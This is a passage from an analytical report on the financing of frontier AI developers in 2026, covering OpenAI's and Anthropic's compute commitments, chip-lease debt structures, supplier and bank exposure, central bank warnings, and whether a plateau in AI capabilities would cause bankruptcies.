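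OpenAI's spending is larger relative to its sales. If the $750 billion covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, OpenAI will spend an average of $150 billion a year, about three times its annualized revenue in November. Rolfes reports that OpenAI's large payments to Oracle begin in 2027.

### A forecast in which Anthropic grows into its bills

Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, published a more hopeful forecast in June, before the prospectus came out. In his central case, Anthropic has revenue of $250 billion to $350 billion in 2030 and free cash flow of $75 billion to $120 billion. The result depends on what share of revenue is left after compute costs. The last column of the table is calculated from Anthropic's third-quarter sales.

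| Case | Revenue left after compute | Revenue in 2030 | Free cash flow in 2030 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | Under 35% | $150–200 billion | $25–40 billion | 23–32% |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $75–120 billion | 40–53% |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $160–225 billion | 58–67% |

Rolfes defines gross margin as the share of sales left after paying for compute, both for training new models and for serving customers. Most accountants would subtract only the compute for serving customers, which cost Anthropic 15 cents per dollar of sales in the first half of 2026. That would put its margin at about 85%, far above the bull case, but because this figure leaves out training, it wouldn't help in judging whether the company can pay for all its compute.

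Rolfes projected that Anthropic would have 44% of its second-quarter revenue left after paying for compute. The prospectus later showed that the figure was 52%. He regarded the third quarter as the real test, because a discount on the compute Anthropic rents from SpaceX ended in July. Without the donation-matching charge, Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter would have been about 8%, the same as in the second, so profitability stopped improving that quarter but did not collapse.

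Anthropic could probably pay for an average year of its commitments in all of these cases. That average, $117 billion, would be a third to just under half of revenue in the base case and 58% to 78% in the bear case, though payments in 2030 could be well above it. Rolfes expects the bear case to wipe out 70% to 81% of the company's $965 billion valuation at the time. Shareholders would lose heavily, but the company would keep paying its suppliers.

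But sales more than double even in Rolfes's bear case. He was valuing Anthropic's shares and did not model flat or falling sales, the cases in which the company would risk insolvency. His forecast therefore supports the view that Anthropic can cover its commitments if it keeps growing at a moderate rate, but it does not help in judging how likely that growth is.

### What the forecasters disagree about

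Revenue growth is the largest source of disagreement, and recent history can support very different forecasts. Epoch AI (2026) found that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, after more than quadrupling in 2025. An analyst who extends that trend for just two years will find no funding gap.

Extending trends has a mixed record, however. Before mid-2026, Epoch AI fitted lines to each company's revenue and expected Anthropic, growing about tenfold a year, to overtake OpenAI around the middle of that year. Anthropic did overtake it. The same analysis estimated OpenAI's growth at 3.4-fold a year, with a 90% range of 3.3 to 3.6. At that rate, OpenAI's revenue would have grown from about $20 billion at the start of 2026 to roughly $70 billion by the end of the year. By November it had reached $50 billion. The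 narrow range reflects how well the line fits past sales, not the chance that the trend will end. Epoch AI called the method "aggressive" and warned that growth this fast often slows.

A more careful method starts with how often companies have grown that fast before, then adjusts as results come in. Morgan Stanley (2026) applied it to OpenAI's forecast of $145 billion in revenue for 2029. Reaching that from $3.7 billion in 2024 required growth of 108% a year for five years. After two very good years, OpenAI has revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and would need to grow about 61% a year for the remaining three. The forecast is more believable than when OpenAI made it, even after a poor autumn.

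HSBC and OpenAI disagreed more about costs than about revenue. They expected similar revenue in 2030. But in 2025 OpenAI told investors it would burn $115 billion through 2029, according to a report in The Information that Morgan Stanley cites, while HSBC estimated $282 billion through 2030. The extra year probably doesn't account for all of the difference. HSBC had included the new cloud contracts, and OpenAI's later forecasts moved closer to HSBC's. OpenAI now expects to burn $85 billion in 2026 and 2027 alone.

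Some optimistic forecasts also assume large advances in AI. *'Overstretched' valuations, and Anthropic growing 50% in a few weeks*, written by an investor, says that its revenue figures require artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, by 2029. Readers who doubt that date have reason to disregard the revenue figures too.

Many forecasters also have something to gain. Rolfes reports that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were leading OpenAI's planned share sale, and that both banks, along with JPMorgan, were discussing similar work for Anthropic. Banks earn fees when such sales succeed. Barclays published an optimistic view of OpenAI days before HSBC's forecast, but zhangxinyue (2025) reported that it relied heavily on OpenAI's internal outlook, so it provided little independent confirmation. Amodei's warning about reckless spending made his own company,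 Anthropic, look prudent.

### Why a gap is not a probability of bankruptcy

HSBC estimated that OpenAI would need $207 billion in outside funding, but it did not estimate the chance that OpenAI would fail to raise it. The gap would lead to bankruptcy only if investors refused to fill it and suppliers refused to reduce or delay their bills. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance OpenAI will need at least $200 billion, a 20% chance investors would then refuse to provide it, and a 50% chance suppliers would then insist on full payment. The chance of bankruptcy is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 7%. If the chance that investors would refuse is 60% instead, the chance of bankruptcy rises to 21%, even though the funding gap is the same.

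Investors' willingness to fund the gap depends on what they think the company is worth. If they valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion before adding their money, it could raise $207 billion by giving them about 14% of its shares. If its value fell by 70%, it would have to give them about 36% for the same sum. The gap would probably grow too, because weak sales would most likely be what made investors lose faith. If the gap doubled, new investors would have to put in $414 billion, more than the $375 billion the existing company was worth, and many would prefer to wait and buy its assets after it failed.

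## Who bears the loss if a developer cannot pay

When a developer fails, its shareholders lose first, because they get only what is left after the company's debts are paid. How much everyone else loses depends largely on the contracts for its chips and data centers. Often another company borrows the money to buy this equipment and rents it to the developer. That company's lenders lose money if the developer stops paying rent.

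### How one chip lease would unwind

Epoch AI's case study follows a deal of this kind for Anthropic. It pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, which are Google's AI chips, and it works like this:

1. A group of investors agrees to lend $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal (a special purpose vehicle). Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the group, which includes Blackstone and several global banks.
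2. The vehicle draws the money in about 16 stages as racks of chips arrive, with around $24 billion due to be paid out by summer 2027. It buys the racks and owns them.
3. Anthropic leases the racks for five years. Its payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loans.
4. Broadcom, which profits when more TPUs go into use, promises to absorb part of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Such a promise is called a backstop.

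The loans come in three groups, or tranches, with different rights.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop | Repaid from a sale of the racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Money from a sale would go to the senior lenders first. Broadcom would then pay whatever they were still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The junior lenders would get only the sale money left after the senior lenders were repaid in full.

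The next table applies these rules to three invented sale prices. For simplicity, it assumes that the vehicle still owes the full $34.5 billion.

| Racks sell for | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | $2.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $15 billion | $4.5 billion | $15 billion | Nothing |
| $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $0.5 billion |

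The senior lenders therefore depend mainly on Broadcom. As long as Broadcom can pay, they lose money only if the racks sell for less than $1 billion. The junior lenders depend on Anthropic, because they get nothing from a sale until the price passes $30 billion, which is 87% of the debt.

In practice, the vehicle would owe less than $34.5 billion, because it borrows in stages and Anthropic's payments reduce the debt. But the chips would lose value as they aged, so a late default would not necessarily cause a smaller loss than an early one.

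The sale price would also depend on why Anthropic had failed. If it had lost its customers to Google, somebody would probably want the racks. If demand for AI had collapsed everywhere, other developers would be trying to sell chips too, and Broadcom would have to pay the most just as its own chip sales were falling. Taking over the lease would let Broadcom wait for a better price, but it would have to keep making the lease payments in the meantime.

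### What the lenders charged for the risk

The junior lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. On $24 billion of A2 debt, that is $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats this difference as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's backstop, because the A2 lenders also have the right to be repaid first. Even without the backstop, they would have had first claim on the racks and would probably have accepted less than 8.5%.

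The same difference gives a rough idea of how likely the lenders thought a default was. If the junior lenders expected to lose everything in a default and considered the A2 debt safe, the extra 2.75 points would compensate them for a default risk of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over the five-year lease. If they expected to recover half their money, the extra interest would cover a risk of about 5% a year. But lenders also want to be paid for uncertainty and for holding a loan that is hard to sell, which would lower the implied risk. The rates therefore suggest that investors considered a default unlikely but a realistic possibility.

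### The buildings are a separate bet

The data centers for the chips have their own loans. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build space for Anthropic's equipment. Fluidstack rents the buildings from them and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying Fluidstack, Fluidstack might stop paying rent, and Google would then have to protect the lenders against part of the loss.

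If the tenant at one site, Lake Mariner, missed rent, Google could pay it and take over the lease, or make a single payment toward the project's debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer. But Google's support for each building begins only when that building's lease does. Until then, the lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish construction.

The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 chip loans, even though Google is at least as strong a guarantor as Broadcom. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are charging for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's support. A backstop can therefore leave lenders with considerable risk. They would lose especially heavily if a developer failed while its data centers were half built.

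### Will lenders keep lending?

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Its best evidence is the $4.5 billion that investors lent without Broadcom's support. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the deal as the first in a program to finance more than 20 gigawatts for developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, through 2028.

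If the cost per gigawatt stayed about the same, 20 gigawatts would require nearly $700 billion of loans for chips alone. Broadcom could hardly guarantee most of that, even if the loans were never all outstanding at once. Lenders would have to accept more of the risk that developers don't repay, or other large companies would have to guarantee the loans.

OpenAI's difficulties that autumn are a harder test of Epoch AI's conclusion. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that investors disliked how little they could see of the company's finances and how fast it was spending. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), citing the same newspaper, adds that OpenAI gave investors more time to commit. One adviser described "lots of arm twisting" of existing shareholders.

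This doesn't refute Epoch AI, because it studied loans secured on chips and buildings, while OpenAI was selling shares. A lender who can seize the chips and call on Broadcom has much less to fear than a shareholder, who would be paid last. But a developer that loses money pays its rent partly with shareholders' money, so if shareholders stop investing, the lenders' position gets worse too.

Investors had become choosier, but other companies could still raise money at the time. In November, Anthropic completed its record share sale and SpaceX arranged $32 billion of debt for chips, according to Faisal (2026) in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. Epoch AI had forecast much larger deals only if the developers and the market kept growing. OpenAI's revenue had grown during the year, but Landymore reports that in September the company cut the annualized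 figure it had given investors a month earlier by nearly $20 billion. Epoch AI's conclusion looks right for Anthropic in 2026 but less certain for a developer whose sales fall that far short of what it told investors.

### Debt at the suppliers

OpenAI's suppliers have borrowed heavily in the expectation that it will pay them. In November 2025, the Financial Times put their debt at about $96 billion, a figure that *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt* (Edwards, 2025) breaks down. SoftBank, Oracle and the data-center operator CoreWeave had borrowed $30 billion, and Blue Owl Capital and Crusoe had borrowed $28 billion, for a total of about $58 billion. The remaining $38 billion had not yet been borrowed and was still under discussion between Oracle, the data-center company Vantage and their banks.

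CoreWeave was the most exposed of the companies for which Edwards gives details. It had $14 billion of debt and $39.1 billion of future data-center leases, against expected revenue of about $5 billion for the year. Its customers had signed contracts worth $56 billion, enough to cover the debt and leases if every customer paid in full and CoreWeave had no other costs. Investors were already nervous, and insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about 6.4% of the insured amount per year, up from 3.6% in September 2025. Insuring Oracle's debt cost about 1%.

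A year later, CoreWeave's position looked worse. Faisal reports that its unsecured notes due in 2031, which have no specific assets behind them, were trading at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielding around 18%. An investor who bought them at full price and sold at that price would have lost about a quarter of their money without any default. Citi and JPMorgan were reportedly trying to sell portfolios of AI loans, which would move the risk to other investors.

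Even so, borrowing across the sector kept growing. By October 2026, new debt for advanced computing had passed $680 billion, about five times the total for all of 2023, according to the Federal Reserve report summarized in 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026). This debt made up about 31% of investment-grade borrowing (debt that rating agencies consider relatively safe) by companies outside finance, compared with less than 6% in 2023. Private loans make the full amount hard to measure.

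### Suppliers that pay their own customers

Some suppliers also own part of the companies they sell to. Nvidia has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, all of which use its chips. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that 14 deals of this kind made since 2023 involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. The funding came to 68 cents for every dollar of promised revenue.

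In a hypothetical deal, a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares in a developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, and its stock may rise if investors take them as a sign of demand. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, the chipmaker has really spent $4 billion on the shares. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses that $4 billion, but investors who bought the chipmaker's stock expecting another $10 billion of sales every year could lose far more.

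Economists at the European Central Bank make a similar criticism, saying that such deals "inflate the expected revenues" of both the chipmaker and the company buying the chips (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). The deals also inflate profits, because Alphabet and Amazon record income when their stakes in Anthropic rise in value.

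Chipmakers also sometimes guarantee that used chips will keep a certain value. As 樊 explains, this helps smaller companies borrow against the chips, but it exposes chipmakers to larger losses than the debts on their balance sheets suggest. If a buyer failed, a chipmaker that had also invested in it could lose its stake and future sales and have to pay out on the guarantee.

Sales can be real even when a supplier funds the buyer. Anthropic, for example, uses the chips it rents to serve businesses that pay with their own money. But circular deals make it harder to tell how much demand would remain if suppliers stopped funding it.

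### How worried the central banks are

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 26, 2026 calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thinks that as this financing grows, it connects more parts of the global financial system, so trouble in one market is more likely to spread to others. High government debt and rising interest rates add to the danger, because problems could occur in several areas at once and governments would have less room to respond.

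The Bank of England expects hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That would be about 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The share is far below the Federal Reserve's 31% because the Federal Reserve also counts other AI borrowers and leaves financial companies out of the comparison. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside funding.

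Central banks have also added up payments that companies have promised but don't yet record as debt. Under American rules, for instance, a company doesn't record a lease until it starts using the building or equipment. The totals overlap, so adding them together would count many obligations two or three times.

| Central bank | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Leases that haven't started, contracts that require payment regardless of use, and guarantees of resale value, at seven companies | More than $3 trillion |
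| ECB | Commitments off the balance sheet at eight companies, including Anthropic, Nvidia and Broadcom | More than $4 trillion |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers' debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities | Slightly more than $4 trillion |

The first total comes from Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) stresses that the Bank's figure measures obligations, not losses. A company with a 15-year data center lease owes a lot of money but also gets to use the data center. If it broke the lease, the owner would lose only the part of the rent that no other tenant would pay.

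Many companies could have to face these obligations at the same time. If earnings disappointed, the ECB expects that the debt behind the buildout would gradually appear on the companies' own balance sheets and their credit ratings would suffer. In a speech covered in EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said that investors may find it harder to work out who would bear the losses as deals become more complicated. Frightened lenders might then pull back from sound borrowers as well as weak ones.

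Banks look fairly safe for now. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) suggests that euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, though they could suffer through their links to investment funds and other non-banks. The largest American banks are much more exposed. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) describes nearly $1 trillion in exposure to technology companies, data-center developers, private lenders and utilities. Some of these borrowers are very profitable and would survive the failure of OpenAI or Anthropic, so a single bankruptcy probably would not put most of that sum at risk. The Federal Reserve still considers the banking system sound.

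The Bank of England also judges the British financial system resilient, and a recent fall in share prices tested that resilience. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week in November, according to Morningstar, before prices partly recovered. The Bank found that some hedge funds had made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but that other markets had felt little effect. This is good evidence that the system can absorb a large fall in share prices, but weaker evidence that it can absorb defaults. Shareholders can keep their shares after a fall, while a lender who doesn't get paid may be unable to pay its own creditors.

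The IMF has modeled bank losses in a general economic shock, not in an AI crash. In its adverse scenario, banks holding 22% of global banking assets would have less capital than regulators require, compared with 18% a year earlier, though global banks would remain resilient overall. The result helps in judging how well banks could cope with a deep recession, but not whether an AI company's failure would cause one.

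### Private losses and public ones

The first losses from a developer's failure would fall mostly on investors who chose the risk and expected to profit from it. The developer's shareholders would probably lose nearly everything. The junior lenders in Anthropic's chip deal charged 8.5% interest because they might not get their money back. Broadcom and Google gave guarantees in order to sell more chips and cloud services. If the two companies have to pay, their shareholders have little claim to public sympathy, and Google at least has plenty of other income.

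Some of the people whose money is being lent made no such choice. Epoch AI lists insurers among the investors in this kind of debt, and Vamvakidis and Wu report that some pension funds and insurers hold private loans that are hard to sell. A retired teacher could lose money on a data center she has never heard of. Legally, that would still be a private loss, but politicians would find it much harder to ignore than a loss at Apollo.

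Losses could reach people with no investments if lenders became scared or short of cash. Private lenders have promised many companies credit on demand, and Vamvakidis and Wu warn that borrowers could draw on it all at once in a crisis, leaving less to lend to other businesses. The Bank of England worries that investors with large losses on AI stocks might have to sell government bonds, which would raise governments' borrowing costs. A recession would reduce employment and tax revenue even if no government guaranteed or rescued an AI company.

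The public may already be paying for the AI boom. The Bank of England thinks AI companies' demand for money may be pushing up interest rates worldwide, which makes mortgages and government debt more expensive. The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde (2026), told two members of the European Parliament that hyperscalers' euro bonds had so far had no significant effect on government bond yields. Both could be right, since she was writing about one currency's bond market and the Bank about global rates. Any such cost would come from the size of the boom, whether or not a company goes bankrupt.

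If one developer failed because a competitor had better models, the losses would probably stay mostly private. Other companies would want its chips, and its customers would keep spending money on AI elsewhere. The public would face much more danger if demand fell across the whole industry, because guarantors, suppliers and lenders would all be in trouble together. The IMF proposes limiting borrowing, partly by requiring banks to hold more capital against loans to AI and private credit and to avoid lending too much to either. Such rules would make compute more expensive to finance and might slow AI somewhat, but they would protect the public mainly by making a crash less damaging.

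## Whether a plateau in AI capabilities would bring companies down

Demand could fall across the AI industry if capabilities plateaued, meaning that new models stopped being much better than old ones for a lasting period. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told the Guardian in January 2026 that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall". He thought this could cause a financial crash, because many of the people investing trillions of dollars expect advances to continue at about the current pace. But he also called a plateau unlikely, according to Landymore in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*.

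In October 2025, David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital went further in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, arguing that only artificial general intelligence would justify the spending companies were proposing for the next decade. He thought progress had already slowed, even though developers were training models on much larger clusters of chips. In his view, companies were spending as if general intelligence were getting closer, while leading researchers were pushing back their forecasts of when it would arrive.

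The technology analyst Benedict Evans told the Guardian that ordinary uses of AI could be enough. Landymore quotes him as saying that AI will change how advertising, search, software and social networks work, whether or not anyone builds general intelligence. Evans added that the oil and gas industry spends about $600 billion a year, so AI spending on that scale is not impossible. A few weeks later, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, he put the 2026 infrastructure plans of the four largest cloud companies alone at $650 billion or more, which is above the oil and gas figure.

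Evans's optimism also applies much better to Google and Meta than to OpenAI. Google and Meta can use AI to earn more from the advertising they already sell. OpenAI has to get people to pay for the AI itself or to view new ads, and Evans argued that it had no unique technology and no product that locked its users in. OpenAI could therefore fail even if he is right that AI will be a huge business.

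### What ordinary uses would have to earn

In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn (2026) estimates how much customers would have to spend to justify the data centers. He starts with the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expected the largest cloud companies to spend on data centers in 2026. He doubles that figure so that the cloud company and the AI company together keep a 50% margin. The 2026 spending would therefore require $1.5 trillion of revenue over the life of the equipment. Adding up the years since ChatGPT's launch in 2022 gives about $3 trillion.

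If companies kept building at the 2026 rate, customers would eventually have to spend $1.5 trillion every year, about 14 times OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue of $105 billion in August. If a plateau stopped the building, customers would only have to pay $3 trillion for the equipment that already exists. Spread over five years, that is $600 billion a year, or just under six times the August figure. The real gap is smaller, because the $105 billion excludes every other AI company and whatever Google and Meta gain from better advertising.

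So revenue from today's uses does not come close to covering the cost of the buildout, which supports Cahn's original claim. But a plateau would also reduce that cost if companies could stop building. By July, Cahn was more hopeful about revenue, writing that AI coding had made it clearer how data centers could earn their money back.

### From a stall to a missed payment

For a plateau to bankrupt a developer, roughly the following would have to happen:

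1. New models stop being noticeably better than old ones.
2. Rivals catch up with the leading developers.
3. Competition pushes prices down.
4. Revenue falls short of what a developer expected when it ordered its compute.
5. Investors stop covering the shortfall.
6. The developer cannot make the payments it owes under its contracts.

Any step in this sequence might not happen, starting with the plateau. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in the summer of 2025 and revived fears that progress was stalling, but Google's Gemini 3 models restored some confidence that November. Cahn wrote his October post between the two releases. A real plateau would look just like such a pause for many months. This makes it more dangerous, because developers could keep signing data center contracts before anyone was sure that progress had stopped.

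Rivals would probably catch up if a plateau lasted. In February 2026 Evans counted about half a dozen organizations with roughly equal frontier models, and he put Chinese developers about six months behind. A six-month lead matters a lot while the leader keeps improving, but it disappears six months after the leader stops. A developer could keep its lead if it had data that others couldn't get, such as records in companies' business software. It could also stay ahead if its models learned continuously from their users, since the most popular model would then become the best.

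High costs might keep rivals out as well. Evans compares AI to chipmaking, where the cost of a state-of-the-art factory doubled every four years and only TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, is left at the cutting edge. But this comparison is much less reassuring in a plateau, because TSMC's rivals dropped out as each generation cost more than the last. If AI developers stopped needing ever larger training runs, a rival would have to match a fixed level of capability, which better chips and methods would make cheaper to reach every year.

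### How far prices would fall

Dwarkesh Patel argued to Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a developer can charge only for how much better its model is than the alternative, so its profits depend on fast progress continuing forever. Amodei disagreed. He expects three or four large developers to survive, as in cloud computing, because entering the business takes enormous amounts of money and expertise. He also thinks models differ from one another more than cloud services do.

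Amodei referred to the Cournot equilibrium, an economic model in which a few companies each decide how much to supply, given what the others supply. In this model, prices fall as more companies enter the market but stay above cost. In the simplest version, with identical companies and demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises, *n* companies charge a markup over cost that is 2/(*n* + 1) of a monopolist's. Three companies would keep half of a monopolist's markup, and six would keep 29%.

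This argument is weaker for a plateau because Cournot's companies keep prices up by limiting supply, and AI developers have ordered their compute years in advance. If they no longer needed half of it for training, they would have good reason to sell the spare capacity for anything above the cost of running it. Evans (2026) already doubted in the middle of the year that the industry could keep prices up once the compute shortage ended, because it had too many competitors. Patel's argument therefore seems stronger than Amodei's for the first few years after a plateau, when the surplus would be largest. Amodei's may be right later, after some developers have left the industry.

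Cheaper competitors have not ruined AI developers so far. In late 2025 the economist Servaas Storm predicted in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* that Chinese rivals would drive prices down while American companies' costs kept rising. He compared DeepSeek's R1, at $0.14 per million tokens (the pieces of text that models process), with OpenAI's o1, at $7.50. At those prices, a news website that used 500 million tokens a month to summarize its articles would pay $70 for R1 or $3,750 for o1. Yet Anthropic's sales multiplied in 2026, and serving its customers cost little compared with those sales. Businesses were willing to pay for a better model even when a much cheaper one was available. If capabilities plateaued, they would have less and less reason to pay the higher price.

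### Why revenue and funding might hold up

Lower prices don't always mean lower revenue, because people may use more. Evans gives the example of mobile data, where traffic has grown more than 1,500-fold over 15 years and phone networks now take in about $1 trillion a year. But the networks also spend about $200 billion a year on equipment, and their shares have been flat for decades because other companies make most of the money from what people do on their phones. An AI developer in that position could pay its bills and still be a very poor investment for anyone who bought shares at the peak.

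Customers could also keep finding new uses for models that had stopped improving. In December 2025, Cahn's *AI in 2026* predicted that general intelligence would be delayed into the 2030s while businesses and consumers adopted AI as quickly as ever. He was wrong to expect a slow year for the technology, but slow progress is compatible with rapid adoption. A hospital that has barely started using AI, for example, can spend several years finding uses for today's models.

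Investors' reactions are harder to predict. Some would have invested because they expected general intelligence, and they might sell as soon as they stopped believing in it, even if revenue was still growing. In that case funding would dry up before prices fell, and a developer that still needed outside money would be in trouble at once. Other investors might prefer a steadier business whose profits they could estimate. *Understanding the AI Bubble* distinguishes infrastructure for training models, where there could be a bubble, from applications and the infrastructure for running models, which need more investment. If investors agreed, some of their money would move to other parts of the industry instead of leaving it.

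A developer that ran short of money could still ask its suppliers to accept smaller or later payments, or rent out its spare compute. Mark Zuckerberg said in May 2026 that Meta would resell capacity if it had built too much. Renting out compute would be easy in a shortage like that of 2026 but very hard in a general plateau. As Evans pointed out, if AI turned out to need less compute in general, every other company would be selling too.

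### A plateau in Anthropic's accounts

A plateau would also save developers money. Amodei illustrated this on the Dwarkesh Podcast with made-up numbers. A model costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns $2 billion over its life. But that same year the developer spends $10 billion training the next model, so the company as a whole loses money. If training costs stopped rising, the profit on each model would appear in the company's accounts.

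The table uses Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 to show roughly what would have happened in a plateau that left the company no reason to spend $9.7 billion on developing its next models. The $5 billion for other costs is an estimate based on the company's total spending. Halved revenue means customers use the models as much as before but pay half the price.

| Case (billions of dollars, half a year) | Revenue | Serving customers | Developing models | Other costs | Result |
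|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic spent | 16.3 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 5 | −0.8 |
| Development ends, revenue unchanged | 16.3 | 2.4 | 0 | 5 | +8.9 |
| Development ends, revenue halved | 8.1 | 2.4 | 0 | 5 | +0.7 |
| Revenue halved, but Anthropic still owes the development money | 8.1 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 5 | −9.0 |

If a plateau had led Anthropic to stop all research, with revenue unchanged, its small loss would have become a profit of nearly $9 billion. Prices could have fallen by about 55% before it lost money. These figures are too optimistic because no developer would stop research completely. It would still want to make its models cheaper to run and fix their faults. If Anthropic kept a fifth of its development budget, halving its revenue would produce a loss of about $1.2 billion, which it could easily afford.

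The last case is the dangerous one, and the size of Anthropic's loss would depend on how much of its development budget it could cancel. If it could cut the researchers' pay from that budget but not the compute, its loss would be closer to $6 billion than $9 billion.

A plateau would also be riskier later than the half-year figures suggest, because Anthropic's compute bill is due to rise from about $18 billion a year to an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic would still have to meet those commitments if it ended research.

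If a plateau had instead begun in October 2026 and halved Anthropic's sales from their third-quarter pace, its sales would be $34 billion a year. Non-compute costs at the first-half rate would be about $16 billion a year. With commitments of $70.7 billion in the first year, Anthropic would be about $53 billion short that year and about $99 billion short each year after that. The roughly $264 billion it had available after its share sale would run out in late 2029.

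Anthropic would have about three years to respond to a plateau, so it would be unlikely to go bankrupt quickly. New investors, concessions from suppliers or rent for its spare compute would give it more time. A developer with less cash and more customers who can easily leave would have much less time. A plateau would also be worse if it came after Anthropic had signed another few hundred billion dollars of contracts.

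### OpenAI's stall without a plateau

AI capabilities did not plateau in 2026. According to Evans, coding agents did not really work at the end of 2025, but by the end of May they had become good enough for companies to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars per programmer for them. In June, Favaro and Clark found that the length of tasks AI could complete was still doubling about every four months. Cahn had thought the previous autumn that progress was tapering off, but in July attributed a new surge in data-center spending to models that could work on long tasks.

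OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn anyway, partly because of the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester quoted by Forlini "genuinely hated" some aspects of the model and did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, though he was very impressed by how well it operated a computer.

OpenAI also faced strong competition. Google's Neon model, released in late November, was gaining users, and Anthropic had taken many business customers. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December. That was too late to explain the stall, but it would probably make a recovery harder. Prices were also falling. Even Anthropic had been giving discounts, and a developer with a less popular model would presumably have to offer discounts at least as large.

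OpenAI therefore went through several of the steps from a plateau to bankruptcy while the technology was still advancing. Rivals caught up, revenue missed the company's plan and investors became reluctant. In one respect, OpenAI was worse off than in a plateau, when it could have spent less on research because nobody could build a better model. Its rivals were still improving, so it had to keep spending heavily just to win its customers back.

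Slow adoption could cause a crash too, even if every developer's models kept improving. Investors have paid for revenue that arrives by a certain date, and businesses may not reorganize by then to use the models, even if the models can do the work. If OpenAI's revenue did not double in 2027, it would be less than $70 billion, at least $35 billion below the company's forecast. Even growth of 90%, which would be exceptional in most industries, could start a sell-off in AI.

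The evidence on adoption is mixed. Evans cites OpenAI data showing that 80% of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or less than three a day. OpenAI describes a "capability gap" between what its models can do and what people use them for. Storm cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which nearly two-thirds of respondents said their organizations had not begun to use AI across the whole business.

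Demand for AI coding tools then grew faster than companies had planned for. Uber said in the spring of 2026 that it had already spent its entire AI budget for the year. According to Evans, its chief operating officer admitted that specific gains weren't always easy to identify. Evans also reports that other companies were restricting their spending, while Salesforce raised its budget tenfold. Customers who can't say what they are getting for their money may cut back in a recession, however good the models are. Most of the new demand in the first half of 2026 also came from coding, so a pause in that market would affect the whole industry.

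### What the market fall of December 4 can prove

Shares in AI companies fell sharply on December 4, 2026, after the news about OpenAI's revenue. The Nasdaq Composite lost 2.37% and the S&P 500 lost 1.47%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Oracle, which is counting on about $300 billion from OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years. CoreWeave was down 12%.

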